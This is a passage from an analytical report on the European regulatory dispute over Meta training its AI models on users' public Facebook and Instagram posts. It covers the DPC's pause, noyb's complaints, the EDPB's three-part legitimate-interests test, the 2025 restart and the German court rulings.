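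Meta's version supports part of each account. In a company post, *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way*, Fratta (2024) wrote that the DPC had requested the delay on behalf of the European authorities, and that Meta was disappointed because it had already acted on regulators' feedback and the authorities had known about the plan since March. So the DPC's request stopped the training, but it came three months after the DPC heard of the plan and about a week after noyb complained.

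Other regulators were also pressing the DPC. Hamburg's authority (HmbBfDI), which supervises Meta's German office, had contacted the DPC partly because of complaints from the public, according to the authority's *AI training with personal data on Instagram and Facebook* (2024). Norway's regulator had called the plan's legality "doubtful" two days before noyb filed. It had also said it had the means to stop Meta if the plan was illegal, according to the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Legal complaint against Metas use of personal content for AI training*. The complaints probably hastened the pause, but some regulators had doubts before receiving them. noyb's claim that the DPC had approved the plan is weaker, because it relied on press reports of a "deal" and the DPC says it found problems when it reviewed Meta's first letters.

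Britain's privacy regulator, the ICO, also asked Meta to pause and review the plan after hearing concerns from British users, according to its *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024). Britain is outside the EU and was not one of noyb's 11 countries, so Meta would have faced at least one such request even without noyb or the DPC.

### The case for opt-out and the case for opt-in

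Meta relied on legitimate interests, the legal ground that lets a company use data without asking first. Its main argument was that a model trained without what Europeans write to each other would misinterpret their idioms, local references and current topics, and so offer them only a "second-rate experience". Meta said it would use only posts that adults had chosen to make public, and exclude private messages between friends and family. It also said the model would learn patterns of language from the posts rather than store a file on each person. Anyone could object through a form three clicks away, and Meta promised to honour every objection.

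Fratta also argued that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data while telling people less about it. On this view, the pause punished the company that had been open about its plans. Meta called the pause "a step backwards for European innovation" and for competition in AI.

noyb wanted Meta to ask for consent. In its announcement of the complaints, noyb (2024) objected that Meta's new privacy policy covered far more than public posts. The policy allowed Meta to use almost everything it had collected since 2007, including data from dormant accounts and from third parties, for an undefined "AI technology". People cannot judge whether to object if they do not know what the company will build. noyb also said that once the data was in the system, users seemed to have no way to get it removed.

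noyb also criticised Meta's objection form. It found that the form required a login and personal reasons, and suspected that Meta had designed it so that few people would finish it. Poland's regulator, the UODO, confirmed in *Meta suspends using users' data to train artificial intelligence* that users had to give reasons. noyb's chair, the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, argued that Meta could launch its AI products in Europe whenever it liked if it asked for valid consent.

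Meta only partly answered the complaint that its plan was too broad. Its post of 10 June limited the training to public content, but noyb pointed out after the pause that the privacy policy had not changed, so nothing bound the company to the narrower plan. Meta made the stronger argument about local language, but that shows only that it needs a good supply of European posts, not that it needs the posts of everyone who does not object.

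### One public post under the EDPB's test

The DPC put the dispute's main legal questions to the EDPB in September 2024: when a company can rely on legitimate interests to train or run a model, when a model counts as anonymous, and what follows if the training was unlawful (Data Protection Commission, 2024). The EDPB replied on 17 December with a three-part test for legitimate interests.

Suppose a woman in Cologne wrote a public Facebook post in 2015 about a street festival. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), Meta could train on it only if it passed all three parts:

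- **A legitimate interest.** The interest must be lawful, precisely described and real rather than speculative. The EDPB gives a conversational assistant as an example that may qualify, so Meta should pass if it names that purpose. "AI technology" alone would be too vague.
- **Necessity.** The training must serve the purpose, and no less intrusive method may be available that would work as well. One festival post adds almost nothing to a model, so a regulator would have to look at the whole collection: how many posts Meta takes, and whether it could remove the names.
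- **A balance of rights.** The post reveals little, and its author made it public. But she could hardly have expected in 2015 that Meta would train a language model on it, and the EDPB says that a line in a privacy policy does not create that expectation. Meta can improve its position with extra safeguards, such as an unconditional opt-out before training starts.

Meta has a reasonable case for using this post, provided the woman saw the notice and the form worked.

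Suppose the post also names her neighbour, who has never had a Facebook account, and says that he missed the festival because of a heart operation. Meta's interest is the same, but its case on necessity is weaker because the model can learn how people in Cologne write without learning his name. For the balance of rights, it matters that he has no relationship with Meta, will not receive a notification and cannot use the woman's opt-out. His operation is also health data, a special category that needs a further exception under Article 9 of the GDPR. One exception covers information that people have plainly made public about themselves, but he did not publish this.

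Opt-in would not fully solve the neighbour's problem either, since the woman cannot consent for him. But it would reduce the problem, because Meta would leave out the posts of everyone who ignored the request, including posts that name other people.

The opinion leaves national authorities to decide each case. Armangau reports in *EU data watchdog sets terms for AI model's legitimate use* that the technology industry group CCIA welcomed the opinion as confirmation that companies can train on personal data, while the digital rights network EDRi feared inconsistent enforcement.

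The EDPB's answer on unlawful training gives regulators a reason to act early, because a model may stay in service even after a successful challenge to its training. If the model still contains personal data, the authorities must decide case by case whether unlawful training affects its later use. If the company can show that the finished model is anonymous, the unlawful training should not affect its later use.

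### The restart in May 2025

On 14 April 2025 Meta announced that it would start training on 27 May, 11 months after the original date. It kept the same legal ground and opt-out approach. It also added people's interactions with its AI features to the training data, a source it had only anticipated in 2024.

The DPC reviewed the new plan, collected comments from the other European authorities and listed Meta's improvements. The objection form was easier to use and worked inside the apps across Europe. Users had longer notice, and Meta told them how to make all their old posts private. Meta had also updated its impact assessment and its analysis of legitimate interests, added measures to remove identifying details from the training data, and put filters on the data and the model's output.

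The better objection form helps people who know about the plan and want to refuse. De-identification and filtering matter more for the neighbour because they do not depend on anyone objecting, but they do not make the data anonymous. The opt-out also has to cover old material, because Meta's notice, as quoted in a German judgment translated by PPC Land (2025), applied to all the public information users had shared since opening their accounts.

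In *AI hot mess*, a critique of the case, the law professor Pesch (2025) found that Meta's form made an exception to the company's promise not to train on private messages. If anyone in a chat shares messages with Meta's AI, the company may use them, and the person who wrote them has no say.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) required Meta to report on whether the safeguards worked, but did not prohibit the training. It first expected Meta's report in October 2025. The DPC's annual report for that year says instead that Meta must submit it after completing a training run with EU data. The annual report also says the DPC has "not approved or found compliant" the training, the same wording it used for LinkedIn. Some readers had already taken the DPC's May 2025 statement as permission. For example, Stieffatre (2025) used the headline *DPC approves use of users' public personal data for Meta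 AI training*.

noyb did not accept the new plan. On 14 May it announced that it was sending Meta a cease-and-desist letter and considering a European class action, according to Pesch.

### The German rulings

A German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, went to court first, asking the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent injunction on 12 May. Hamburg's regulator meanwhile began its own emergency procedure to stop Meta from training on Germans' data for at least three months, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reported. The court refused the injunction on 23 May. Four days later, on the day training began, Hamburg dropped its procedure for the sake of a consistent European position.

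The written judgment, published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, applies the three-part test to Meta's whole plan. The judges accepted that a commercial interest in building an assistant adapted to regional customs is legitimate. The consumer group had suggested using anonymised or synthetic data, or training only on people's conversations with the AI. The judges saw no sufficiently reliable alternative and refused to set conditions that no developer could meet.

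The judges were more critical of Meta on the balance of rights. They held that users could have expected this use of their posts only from 26 June 2024, the start date Meta had first announced, so the Cologne woman could not have expected it when she wrote her post in 2015. The judges still allowed Meta to use such older posts because people had about six weeks to object or make them private.

The judges acknowledged that someone in the neighbour's position cannot prevent the use of his data. They considered the intrusion fairly minor because the posts were already public and a detail that appears only once is unlikely to resurface in a model's answers. They also accepted that the training data would certainly contain sensitive information about third parties. Following a rule that the EU's Court of Justice had made for search engines, they held that the ban on using such data would apply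 only after the person concerned asked for its removal.

This is the least convincing part of the ruling. The neighbour would have to find out that a stranger's post mentioned him, and that Meta was training on it, before the law protected him. By then the model may have been trained on the post, and the judges acknowledged that the data can be deleted later only to a limited extent. They also left open whether the Court of Justice should consider the point in full proceedings.

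Lawyers who advise companies were more positive. Freshfields (2025) called the dismissal convincing, and a later article by Taylor Wessing (2025) found useful guidance in it for any company that wants to train on customer data. Pesch objected that the judges had relied on informal statements from a Meta manager and on a one-page DPC press release, issued the night before the hearing, that cited no provision of the GDPR. Some of Pesch's account comes from two people who attended the hearing, one of them on the consumer group's side, but the criticism of the press release does not depend on them. The judges drew support from the DPC's decision not to intervene, and Hamburg's regulator then deferred to the judges, although the DPC says it has not found the training compliant.

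In a second German case, the Dutch foundation SOMI asked a court in Schleswig-Holstein to stop the training, which had begun a month earlier. The court dismissed the application in August 2025 because the matter was no longer urgent. Both German cases were requests for emergency relief, so neither produced a final judgment on whether the training was lawful.

### Why X ended up in court

The DPC treated X more severely because X had already started training. Pesch notes that most users learned from a viral post that X was training its chatbot Grok on their posts by default. After the DPC went to the High Court in August 2024, X eventually agreed to permanently stop using the data and delete the datasets, according to Simmons & Simmons' *DPC 2024 Annual Report* (2025). noyb had filed complaints in eight countries on 12 August, accusing X of using people's data without their consent, according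 to Fortune's *Elon Musk’s X hit with EU privacy complaints in 8 countries* (2024).

In the second quarter of 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into X's use of Europeans' data for AI training. Its list of new inquiries for that year does not include one into Meta's training. Meta had announced its plan, waited when asked and changed its safeguards. Pesch, who is otherwise very critical of Meta, concedes that it gave users more control than its rivals did. The comparison with X gives other developers a reason to tell the DPC about their plans early, but it does not show whether Meta's legal ground is sound.

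### The proposed change to the GDPR

The Commission's proposed Article 88c, on legitimate interests for AI, would give people an unconditional right to object and would still require a company to weigh their rights against its own interests. That would endorse the opt-out model Meta used, but it would not decide whether a particular company had weighed these correctly. A related proposal would allow some special-category data to remain in a training set despite a company's efforts to exclude it, which would make Meta's use of the neighbour's health data easier to defend legally than it is under the Cologne ruling.

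Member states were still negotiating the changes in early 2026. Until lawmakers adopt them, the existing test applies and the DPC can check how a company has used it, as one of its commissioners said in *AI models must apply 'balancing test' for GDPR reviews on legal basis* (Newman, 2026). In practice, the DPC now tolerates training on adults' public posts if there are safeguards and an opt-out, but rejects training on private communications.

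### What the delay cost

Most of the evidence that the delay harmed Europeans comes from Meta. The company held back its Meta AI assistant, which people in the United States could already use. BNN Bloomberg (2024) put Facebook's daily users in Europe at 308 million at the end of 2023. That figure suggests how many people might have tried the assistant, but it does not measure what they lost by waiting. Europeans could use ChatGPT or Google's chatbot in the meantime. Meta launched the assistant in Europe in March 2025, two months before it started training on Europeans' posts, so the launch did not depend on that training, though the assistant's quality may have.

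Developers may have a better claim. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU. It did not plan to withhold them from Britain, which has nearly identical privacy law, and a company representative said that British regulators had been clearer about what the law required. This is Meta's own explanation, but it suggests that the problem was uncertainty about the GDPR rather than its rules. Some of that uncertainty was avoidable, since the DPC learned of Meta's plan to train AI on users' posts in March 2024 but did not ask the EDPB for an opinion until September.

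Comparing Meta's models in a language such as Greek or Dutch before and after they were trained on European posts would directly test the claim about quality. Without such a comparison, it is hard to measure how much harm the 11-month delay did.
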